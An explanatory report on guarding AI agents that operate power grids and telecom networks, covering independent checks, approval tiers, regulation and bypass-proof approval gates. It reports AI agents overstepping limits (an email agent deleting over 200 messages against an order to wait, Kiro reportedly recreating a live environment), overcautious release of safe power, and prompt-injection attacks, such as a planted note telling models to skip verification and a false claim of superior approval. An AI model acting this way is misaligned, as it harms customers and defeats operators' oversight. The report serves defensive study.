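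The independent gate rejected 22 percent of the safe requests, and each rejection wastes solar power or takes up an operator's time. Most of these rejections come from meter error. A typical error of 0.3 percent is about 0.4 volts, enough to push a 125.8-volt reading over the limit. The inequality rejected 56 percent of the safe requests within 0.25 percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those furthest from it. Xia therefore suggests reserving the check for requests with a small predicted margin. The predicted margin comes from the suspect estimate, though, so an operator who follows this advice should set a high cutoff for "small".

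More accurate meters help more than additional ones. Using sixteen meters cut unsafe approvals to 0.2 percent but raised false rejections to 37 percent, because each meter is another chance for an error. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, the inequality's unsafe approvals fell from 4.0 to 1.4 percent, and false rejections fell from 36 to 9 percent.

The 3.1 percent figure is also optimistic. The independent gate approved 20 percent of 143 new unsafe requests when the falsified data was tailored to it. An earlier version had approved 87 percent because its predicted voltage rise still depended partly on the suspect data. Xia corrected this by calculating the rise from the operator's own settings. An independent check therefore needs both a voltage reading and a predicted rise that don't rely on the suspect data.

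### When the records are wrong

Ordinary mistakes in the records caused fewer unsafe approvals than falsified data, but the independent gate removed a smaller share of them:

| Error | Unsafe approved, ordinary gate | Unsafe approved, independent gate with trial step |
|---|---|---|
| A solar system recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| A line with more impedance than recorded | 24% | 10% |
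| A regulator set one step higher than reported | 14% | 1% |
| Automatic voltage control recorded as on, but off | 12% | 3% |

A feeder carries power on three wires, called phases, and many small customers connect to only one of them. If the records put a solar system on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. Smart meter readings don't pass through the falsified channel, but they only partly correct this error because the operator uses the same records to match each meter to a phase.

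The trial step helps here because it tests the prediction itself. If the twin predicts that half of the change will add 0.7 volts and the meters show 1.3, something in the model is wrong, even if nobody knows what. The trial step often missed the problem when there was room for only a quarter of the change, because the difference was then barely larger than the meter noise.

*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) similarly reports, for a quite different kind of estimator, that wrong phase labels reduced accuracy more than wrong line data did. Its test feeder had only seven single-phase customers, and the worst case mislabelled five of them, which exaggerates the effect. Utilities can find many such errors before any agent relies on the records by checking which meters' voltages rise and fall together over time.

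The ordinary gate's tests for bad data did catch two gross errors, a wrong switch position and a misreported capacitor bank. The gate approved no unsafe requests in those cases, but it rejected all the safe requests under the switch error and 57 percent of them under the capacitor error, so somebody has to correct the record before the gate is useful again.

These results all come from one author's simulation of one feeder. Xia also wrote the estimator and designed the gates and the falsified data. Every near-limit request arose in the part of the feeder behind a single voltage regulator. The simulated meters answered without delay, while real on-demand readings take minutes. The ranking of the gates will probably generalize better than the percentages.

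### Why a second language model is a poor substitute

It is cheaper to have another language model review the plan than to install a separate source of data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared the two directly on computer operations such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. Two checks had to approve each action. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that got through:

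| | Both checks read the agent's source | One check reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| The same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped almost four times as much as changing the model. When every source was out of date, even the best combination approved 41 percent, so a source is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the others. The models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, and could hardly do a separate test with financial tables. The independent source made no improvement on that test, since a checker has to understand the evidence to benefit from a better source.

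Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model adds so little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, they both accept it at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time. Using signals from inside the models, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If errors were correlated at those levels, both models would accept 4.2 percent of false claims within a family and 3.3 percent across families, so choosing a different family lowers the rate by only about one percentage point. In their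 tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

### What Claude models did with an independent meter

In November 2026, Xia put three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in charge of the export requests. They could run the state estimator, get predictions from the twin, read the independent meters and carry out a trial step. They could then approve a request in full or in part, reject it, or escalate it.

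The models read the independent meters in 89 to 100 percent of episodes without being told to, although Xia had expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data caused a violation, while a simple script that relied on the estimate approved every request. But the models were also cautious with safe requests. When the data was correct, they released only 68 to 76 percent of the power requested, compared with 96 percent for the script behind the independent gate.

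The result changed when a short note in the data falsely said that the models didn't need to verify the request. Haiku then fully approved two of 29 unsafe requests without checking a meter for either. Sonnet let one through after taking twelve readings, none at the points where the twin predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus approved none. Wrong phase labels led to five more violations across the three models, and writing the rules of the independent check into the prompt did not reduce that number.

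Xia applied the independent gate to decisions the models had already made. The gate removed seven of the eight violations caused by the note and the phase labels, and added none. This supports putting the gate outside the agent, but the evidence is limited to eight violations and to models from one company.

In a second trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In one version the models could ignore it, and in the other the grid accepted only approvals that carried the gate's token. Haiku used the tool in 93 percent of the voluntary episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations on 164 unsafe requests when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could easily explain both differences. Nearly all the violations involved wrong phase labels that the checker had missed.

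Requiring the check adds little when an agent already uses it, and it can't correct the checker's own mistakes. An operator whose agents behave like the two models tested would gain more from repairing phase records than from stricter rules. But nobody knows in advance whether the next model, or the same model after reading a misleading note, will be as careful. A script that never used the checker caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary. When it was mandatory, the script caused none, but it also released no power. For the two models, the requirement reduced safe release by between 2 and 5 percentage points, a modest loss in return for protection against careless agents.

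Other studies give less reason to rely on agents to catch their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of agents on long tasks and found that 72 percent contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. When Zheng and colleagues showed their small models an independent source and let them reconsider 192 unsafe proposals, about 70 percent of the proposals were still unsafe.

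### Evidence the agent did not supply

An engineer who approves a plan from the agent's screen is in the same position as the ordinary gate. If the screen shows 58 Gb/s on C–B, she will calculate 78 as well, and three parties will have agreed on the strength of one old reading. DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification*, a standard for US Department of Energy facilities, defines independent verification as a check by "a separate qualified person". For an agent's plan, the person also needs a separate source:

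| What the agent reports | Its likely source | Where the engineer can look instead |
|---|---|---|
| C–B carries 58 Gb/s | The controller's database | The byte counters on routers C and B |
| A power line is in service | The state estimator's model | A call to the neighbouring control room |
| The voltage has room to rise | The state estimate | Smart meters near the solar systems |
| A customer is on a certain phase | The network records | A crew at the transformer |
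| Calls are getting through | The network's monitoring | Test calls and customers' complaints |

The approval screen can help by showing where each figure originally came from. Zheng and colleagues recommend attaching this information to every tool result and counting all checks with the same origin as one, so that five passed checks that depend on one database would appear as a single piece of evidence.

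The engineer also has to take outside evidence seriously when it contradicts her screen. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, did not know that their alarms had failed. A neighbouring company phoned to report that a line had disconnected and reconnected. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant and did not investigate why it differed from what his own tools showed.

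Something similar happened in Australia in September 2025, after the telecom company Optus upgraded a firewall. Emergency calls failed for 13 hours, but ordinary calls connected and national call volumes looked normal, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls. Customers and the industry ombudsman told the company the calls were failing, but it did not escalate their reports, according to the *Opening Statement* of DITRDCSA, the Australian government department responsible for communications. An operator should treat a conflict between the screen and an outside report as a reason to hold the plan, or to undo it if it has already run.

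Reviewers who check only the plans on which agents disagree can miss errors that the agents share. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, used a mathematical model of nine voting agents that share a fault in 10 percent of cases. If the fault makes each agent wrong 80 percent of the time, checking the close votes leaves an error rate of 7.9 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for checking the same number at random. If it makes each agent wrong 90 percent of the time, checking close votes leaves 10.0 percent and random checks leave 9.4 percent, because almost all the agents then give the same wrong answer and the vote is no longer close. A reviewer should therefore also check some of the plans on which every agent agrees.

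## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An engineer needs several minutes to phone a repair crew or compare the byte counters on two routers before she approves a plan, and an agent can propose changes much faster than that. Operators therefore have to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval and which can run once they pass the machine checks.

### Five criteria

The most important factor in deciding whether an action needs a person's approval is whether it can be reversed. An action is reversible only if it can still be undone after it has gone wrong. An engineer can restore a routing policy in seconds, but a failed software upgrade may leave a base station out of service until a technician drives there, and nobody can undo the harm from switching on a power line while someone is working on it.

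The count of affected customers has to include everyone who depends on the changed setting, and it matters who they are. The Optus firewall upgrade left ordinary calls working, so counting failed calls alone would have made the fault look minor.

New actions are a risk because the operator has no record to judge them by. If an agent has made the same change on the same router fifty times, engineers know what usually happens, but they don't know this for a first attempt or for a familiar change on new equipment.

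Uncertainty in the data matters most when the action leaves little margin, as with the hour-old reading for C–B.

An action that needs a person's approval still needs it when time is short, but the person has to give it earlier. Even if an overloaded line may fail within minutes, urgency doesn't make a wrong switching order less harmful. Power grids have long relied on this kind of early approval. When the grid's frequency drops sharply, relays disconnect blocks of customers within a fraction of a second, using settings that engineers chose in advance.

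It is safer for an operator to judge an action by its worst score on any criterion than by its total score, because in a total a good score on one criterion can hide a bad score on another. For example, switching on a line while a crew is touching it affects very few people, but it could kill them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses only reversibility and impact, and sorts actions in three steps. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then approve low-risk actions, and everything else goes to a person by default, including actions nobody foresaw.

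In one example, a telecom operations centre has five minutes to handle each alert. The agent repairs the faults behind low-priority alerts by itself and must escalate high-priority ones. This rule is easy to build, but an alert's priority measures how bad the fault is, not how risky the repair is. For example, the repair for a minor alert might be to restart a router that carries a whole town's traffic.

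### Eight actions in four tiers

Here is one reasonable way to sort eight actions by the five criteria:

| Tier | Telecom action | Grid action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Read link loads and recent changes | Simulate the loss of a line on a copy of the grid model | Neither changes the live network |
| Run within pre-approved bounds | Give a crowded cell more radio capacity for one evening | Charge or discharge a grid battery by up to 2 megawatts to steady the voltage | Small, familiar and quick to reverse |
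| One approver | Move 20 Gb/s for group 4 from link A–B to the path through C | Transfer 800 homes to a neighbouring feeder during a cable repair | Reversible, but many people depend on facts that may be missing from the database |
| Two approvers | Upgrade the firewall that emergency calls pass through | Switch a line back on after a crew has worked on it | A mistake could kill someone before anyone reversed it |

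The second approver should know something the first does not. For the power line, the crew leader can confirm that everyone is clear, and the control room operator can confirm the position of the switches.

The bounds in the second tier need as much care as an approval, because they replace thousands of approvals. They need to limit the total change as well as the size of each one, since an agent could make ten small changes that add up to a large one. For the congested link, the bounds might let the agent move up to 15 Gb/s of traffic in total per evening, for named groups of customers that exclude hospitals and emergency services. They might also require readings less than five minutes old, a predicted load below 75 Gb/s on every link, and a return to the old policy at midnight. Any action outside the bounds moves up a tier.

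Actions can also change tier over time. If engineers have approved the same evening traffic shift for two months without changing it, they have good grounds to let it run without approval within set limits. The action should need approval again after it goes wrong or after engineers replace a router.

### Matching the depth of the check to the change

Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, propose a tiered scheme for mobile networks that sorts actions by how thoroughly software must check them. They work at Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator whose sister company, Rakuten Symphony, sells network software. Their scheme has three levels:

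- High-impact changes go through a trial on a digital twin, where the twin can simulate them.
- Routine changes get a lighter screening by a model that predicts their effect without a full simulation.
- Real-time control loops run within bounds that engineers have validated beforehand, with no language model involved in the individual decisions.

A change is too risky for the lighter screening if it affects more than one administrative domain, cannot be reversed automatically, is unlike the cases the screening model learned from, or affects a performance measure that is too close to its limit. The rerouting plan would go to the twin under the last condition, because A–B is already over its limit and C–B would end up only 2 Gb/s below its limit.

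The screening model has to predict a range for each performance measure. A change passes only if the whole range stays within the limits until the change has taken full effect. If the limit is 80 Gb/s, a change with a predicted load of 76 to 82 Gb/s doesn't pass, even though the midpoint is 79.

Soldani and colleagues want these ranges to be right 99 percent of the time, which requires at least 99 comparable past cases for each type of action. Even then, the ranges could be wrong more often among the changes the model approves, because a range that is too narrow is more likely to pass. Changes to antenna tilt have to go to a digital twin or a person until somebody has measured how far ahead the predictions stay accurate.

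They also give a formula for the share of actions that the lighter screening can't settle:

*p* = *q* + *p*′(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the share of actions too risky to screen, and *p*′ is the share of the remaining actions that fail a condition during screening. Nobody has measured either one. If *q* were 5 percent and *p*′ were 2 percent, *p* would be 6.9 percent. In a network with a million configuration decisions a day, that would be 69,000 actions a day. If each took one minute on a twin, the operator would need about 48 twins running day and night.

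Nobody has validated the proposed scheme as a whole. Rakuten Mobile uses agents in its live network for radio support and fault investigation, but Soldani and colleagues report no counts, success rates or response times for them. The conditions the researchers set for a full trial are still useful because engineers can check most of them automatically from the network's records.

However, the tiers don't specify who approves a change. Human review appears mainly as a fallback for cases the software can't decide, so a high-impact change that passed its tests on the twin could run without anyone reviewing it. An operator who adopts the scheme should add human approvers to the top tier.

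### A catalogue of tested policies

Operators can also limit the agent to choosing from a short list. *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an Open RAN environment with four ready-made policies for placing and routing traffic. Three of them take the shortest path, minimise delay and minimise energy use, respectively, and the fourth is a learned model that balances several aims. Before each control window, a selector uses the traffic forecast, recent faults and the operator's current priority to pick one policy. That policy then handles every request in the window under its own limits on bandwidth and delay.

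The selector is a small learning program, not an LLM. Racedo and colleagues leave out language models so that they can study the choice of policy by itself, and they argue that an unconstrained LLM should not directly modify a network's configuration. However, an LLM agent could work from the same kind of catalogue.

This lets people approve policies instead of individual plans. Engineers can test four policies under hundreds of traffic patterns before any agent uses them, which they can't do for a plan that an agent hasn't written yet. The agent can still pick the wrong policy, for example by saving energy just before a stadium fills up. The selector learns from a score that the software calculates after each window, so a low score can't prevent the first bad choice.

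The larger drawback of a catalogue is its inflexibility. None of the four policies could move group 4 and leave hospital traffic alone, so an engineer would have to write a new policy or make the change herself. A catalogue suits decisions that recur every hour much better than repairs after unusual faults.

### What autonomy levels say about people

Telecom companies often describe their progress in autonomy levels. The scale from the industry association TM Forum runs from Level 0, where people do all the work, to Level 5, where the system does all of it in every situation. People share the analysis and decisions with the system at Level 3, but the system takes over both within a defined scope at Level 4, while people help set the goals and deal with exceptions.

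A level applies to one scenario rather than a whole company. Rakuten Mobile's Level 4 assessment covers saving energy in its radio network, so it provides no evidence about how safely the company's agents would reroute hospital traffic. NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, has a separate scale for agents, and Soldani and colleagues warn that the levels on the two scales don't correspond one to one.

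Their own target is NGMN Level 4 "within Level 5 governance". Agents act within policy, while people keep authority over exceptions and over decisions such as when to introduce or retire an agent. The operator must also have tested that it can halt the agents and recover. This defines the human role in general terms, but an engineer can't tell from the level alone whether tonight's change needs her approval. A regulator told that a network is at Level 4 should ask which scenario the level applies to and which actions count as exceptions.

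### Why sending everything to a person can reduce safety

It may seem safest to skip the sorting and have a person approve every action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this could backfire. A filter gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to one reviewer, whose reliability falls as the requests pile up:

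*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, and *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With *C* = 25:

- At 20 requests, the reviewer is still within capacity, so *r* = 1.
- At 50 requests, *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so the reviewer misses every second dangerous action.

From 65 requests on, *r* stays at 0.2. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous by Turan's own labels:

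| Reviewer's capacity, *C* | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few requests lets dangerous actions run unseen, and sending too many exhausts the reviewer.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation doesn't show how fast real engineers tire. No people took part, even in a separate test of how much reviewers agree, which used three language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, while real engineers make mistakes even when fresh and take breaks.

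The result also depends on the filter, because sending the reviewer fewer actions improves safety only if the filter can tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If it picked actions at random, sending more of them to the reviewer would always help, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five and an action that skips review gets no check. An operator therefore needs evidence that its machine checks work before it relies on them to shorten the queue.

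Besides reducing the number of requests, an operator can add reviewers. In Turan's model, if two reviewers split 50 requests evenly, both would stay fully reliable. An operator can also reject or postpone doubtful actions when the queue is full. Letting them run unreviewed is usually the worst choice on a live network.

The three language models disagreed about which actions were risky. The pragmatic one marked 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human engineers may agree more or less than the models did, but tiers that depend on each engineer's sense of risk will probably vary from one shift to the next, and written criteria reduce that variation.

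### The dispute over approving each action

The main argument against requiring a person to approve every action is that there are too many decisions to review. Soldani and colleagues assume, for illustration, a national network with between 100,000 and a million cells and about a million configuration decisions a day. At one minute per decision, the operator would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Soldani and colleagues propose keeping ordinary automation for routine actions and allowing agents only with limited authority, validation, an audit trail and a means of recovery.

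Companies that sell or promote automation often describe a smaller role for human approval. Neither NVIDIA nor Deutsche Telekom describes a step at which a person approves a change. NVIDIA sells hardware and software for telecom networks, and Deutsche Telekom, an operator, has an interest in presenting its own agent well.

Other systems involve a person in every change. Cui and colleagues' internet draft has an operator review every configuration the agent generates, and the agents at CAISO and DOCOMO make recommendations but leave the action to staff. The best argument for this approach is that preset limits cover only the situations someone anticipated, while a person may know about an insurer's contract or a repair crew's visit. A named approver also gives a regulator someone to question after an outage.

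The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they are often counting different decisions. Most of the million daily decisions are tiny adjustments that no one proposes to review. If one in a thousand were consequential, 21 people could review all 1,000 each day, with one person spending ten minutes on each. A national operator could afford a team of that size, though it is substantial.

Nobody seems to have published what share of agents' actions are consequential. Soldani and colleagues withdrew an earlier estimate that 1 to 5 percent of operations would involve a language model, because their two live examples didn't support it. An operator can measure its own share by running the agent in recommendation mode for a month and counting how many actions fall into each tier.

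The harder disagreement is over actions that are both consequential and urgent. If an overloaded line will fail in three minutes, a reviewer may not have time to check the agent's plan carefully, and approval without a careful check may be worthless. The case for bounded autonomy is strong here, as long as engineers have already approved the response and tested it for that kind of emergency. An agent should not have the same freedom to carry out a new response that it devises during the emergency. For less urgent actions, the case for requiring approval also depends on whether reviewers notice bad plans, which only experiments with people can show.

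### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight duties, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
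- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action. Its only two-person rule covers identifying people from biometric data, so an operator that requires two people to approve an action on a power line does so by choice. The system must also halt in a safe state when stopped. Stopping halfway through a switching sequence may leave customers without power, so each plan needs marked points where it is safe to stop.

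Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that supply the system) and deployers (those that use it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

It is less clear which agents count as high-risk. The critical-infrastructure category covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's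 physical integrity, and the authorities must have designated the company using it as a critical entity.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists systems that optimise a telecom network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets as examples that are out of scope, which would exclude most telecom agents in use today. In the power grid, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown is in scope. But one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is out of scope, and so is one that warns the control room of a coming outage as one safeguard among several. The grid examples are hard to tell apart, and a utility's agent that recommends switching actions could be in or out of scope.

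The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Human involvement, such as an approver added by a utility, does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, adds two rules on what counts as a safety component. The first excludes systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation, but the second includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A rerouting agent that could cut off emergency calls might well be a safety component under the second rule, even though the Commission's draft, which predates the amendment, leaves network optimisation out. An operator of such an agent should get legal advice rather than rely on the draft's example.

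The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that goes live in November 2027 could therefore run for years without these duties.

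Companies that want to prepare have little technical guidance so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. The rest, including any on human oversight, are still in development.

Cyber security agencies in the United States, Australia and several partner countries issued joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power generation. The guidance is non-binding but stricter than the AI Act about language models. It advises against letting LLMs make safety decisions and calls for people to remain responsible for safety, with failsafes in case the AI goes wrong. Under the scheme above, following this advice would rule out an LLM agent as the final judge of any action in the top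 two tiers.

Rules on grid staff are older and binding. In North America, reliability standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time operating positions with people certified by NERC, the body that sets the grid's reliability standards. An agent can't be certified, so it can't replace the operator on shift. But the standard doesn't require the operator to approve each command, and grids have long used automatic controls that adjust power stations every few seconds. A utility that lets an agent switch lines would still have to decide and record which of the agent's commands need the certified operator's approval.

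## Building an approval step the agent cannot bypass

An approval rule protects customers only if commands can't run without approval. If an engineer just tells the agent to ask first, that protection depends on the language model following the instruction every time. It is safer to remove the agent's ability to run commands and have separate software run each one only after a person approves it.

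### An agent that had orders to ask first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her main one.

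The larger inbox had triggered a technical process that removed her instruction, according to Dataconomy. A language model can follow only the text in its context, so the instruction no longer had any effect. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes on his weblog show Yue asking the agent what it was doing while it ran one command after another. She couldn't stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ran to the computer and killed every process on it. The agent then admitted that it had violated her rule and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but nothing enforced that promise.

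This is one person's account of one inbox, but it supports the conclusion Yan (2026) draws from it in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The weeks of good behaviour were poor evidence that the agent would keep behaving well, because the failure depended on the amount of mail. An agent that always asks first on a testbed with three phones could stop asking on a live network that produces thousands of alarms.

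### The Kiro incident at Amazon

Amazon and the press disagree about a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder. The tool reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review its changes.

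Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and it rejects the newspaper's claim of a second event. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

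Fortune (2026) later reported that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that this reference had disappeared before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintained that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The document covers a wider group of incidents, so it doesn't establish what happened in December.

The two sides mostly disagree about whom to blame, but in both accounts someone's access rights were broad enough for a damaging change to reach a live system. A default permission prompt doesn't help if the user's rights let the tool skip it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which lets a second person stop a change whether an engineer or an agent proposed it.

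### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, explain why agents make this problem worse. Before agents, the person who approved a software change usually also held the credential needed to carry it out. Now the agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change on another screen, and the change can go ahead without her approval.

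One proposal is to give the credential for making changes to only one small program, the commit adapter, which blocks any action that lacks a valid approval record. An attacker who took over the agent could then prevent changes but could not forge an approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

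For the congested link, this means the agent's account on router A can read settings but not write them. The agent also must not be able to read the adapter's password or open a terminal on a machine that stores it. The approve button needs the engineer's own login, because an agent that can press it has as much power as one that has the password. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists four requirements for telecom operators, the first of which is that whatever generates a proposal must not have the authority to commit it.

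### One request through the Greek grid system

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built and tested such an approval step in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. Their agent answers operators' questions using a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, which has 35 connection points and 46 lines. A gate, which they call the governance layer, stands between the language model and the twin.

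The agent has nine tools. Six only read data or run simulations without side effects. The other three need approval: one simulates the loss of one or more lines, and two start forecasts. None of the nine can switch a real line, so the tests cover the approval mechanism but not live control.

Suppose an operator types "Simulate the loss of lines 14 and 22 at 18:00 on 3 March". The request passes through these steps:

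1. **Proposal.** The language model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. It may produce only a tool request or a final answer, and the gate treats either one as data and never runs it as code.

2. **List of allowed tools.** The gate rejects any tool that isn't among the nine.

3. **Argument check.** The gate compares the arguments with the tool's schema. It would reject a request for 31 February before any simulation started.

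4. **Step limit.** The gate skips a call that repeats an earlier one and counts the rest. After five attempts, the default limit, it makes the model give a final answer. The limit applies to the number of steps, while separate timeouts limit how long each one takes.

5. **Approval token.** The line-loss simulation needs approval, so the gate stops and creates a token, a code that authorises this one call. The dashboard shows the operator what the agent wants to run. She has to confirm it there, and typing "yes" in the chat doesn't count.

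6. **Execution.** Her confirmation sends the token back. The gate checks it and starts the simulation with the arguments she approved.

7. **Audit trail.** The gate stores every call, blocked request and approval with its arguments and outcome. It records the use of a token and the completion of the call as two events, so an investigator can find a call that somebody approved but that never finished.

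Each restriction on the token closes a different gap:

| What the token fixes | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The user | Someone else uses an approval meant for this operator |
| The session | An approval from one conversation authorises a call in another |
| The tool | An approval for a simulation starts a forecast |
| The arguments | An approval for lines 14 and 22 runs with line 30 |
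| One use | A single approval authorises the same action again and again |
| An expiry time, 300 seconds by default | The operator approves a picture of the grid that is hours old |

The single-use rule also has to work when two copies of a token arrive at the same time. So all the gate's processes share one record of tokens, and only the first process to claim a token can use it.

### How numbers reach the operator

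The language model must refer to simulation results by label instead of typing them. After a simulation, ordinary software reduces the solver's output to a short list of facts and labels them F1, F2 and so on. F1 might be "highest line loading, 87 percent, 18:00, line-loss simulation". The model writes "The most heavily loaded line reaches F1", and the gate replaces the label with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number or uses a label that doesn't exist, the gate withholds the answer and shows the solver's summary instead.

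Each answer ends with a list of the facts it used and the call that produced them. The software never turns a missing measurement into a zero. When the solver finds no solution, the software reports that the assessment is unavailable rather than reporting that the grid has no violations.

The model still writes the words around the numbers and could describe a loading of 97 percent as comfortable. A number can also be copied correctly but be the wrong one for the question. In 11 of 310 test runs on ordinary questions, the model chose the wrong data or arguments, such as the generation forecast when the operator had asked for the demand forecast. The list at the end of the answer names the data source, so an operator who reads it can catch this mistake.

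### What the tests found

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including routine questions, malformed requests, failing services and 14 attacks. One attack hides instructions in the data a tool returns, and another uses a claim that a superior has already given approval. They ran each task five times with the model Mistral-Nemo 12B, for 590 runs in total.

The model succeeded in 93.7 percent of the runs. The gate's four rules held in every run: no unlisted tool ran, no run exceeded the step limit, no gated action ran without approval, and every number in an answer came from the software. Under attack, the model proposed an unlisted tool 15 times, and the gate blocked it each time.

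Four models then did every task three times, which makes 1,416 runs. Success ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 percent depending on the model, and the rules again held in every run, though a clean record on a fixed set of tasks doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. To find out what each control contributes, the researchers switched them off one at a time and reran the tasks that depend on it:

| Control switched off | Result |
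|---|---|
| Argument check | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| List of allowed tools | All 9 calls to unlisted tools got past the gate |
| Approval gate | All 45 gated requests ran without approval |
| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 calls |
| Check on numbers in answers | 1 of 132 answers contained an unsupported number |
| Check on numbers and the summaries | 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported numbers |

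The nine unlisted calls did no harm because the model had invented the tools it called. When the list was turned off, a harmless extra tool that the researchers had planted did run, so a real unlisted tool would have run too.

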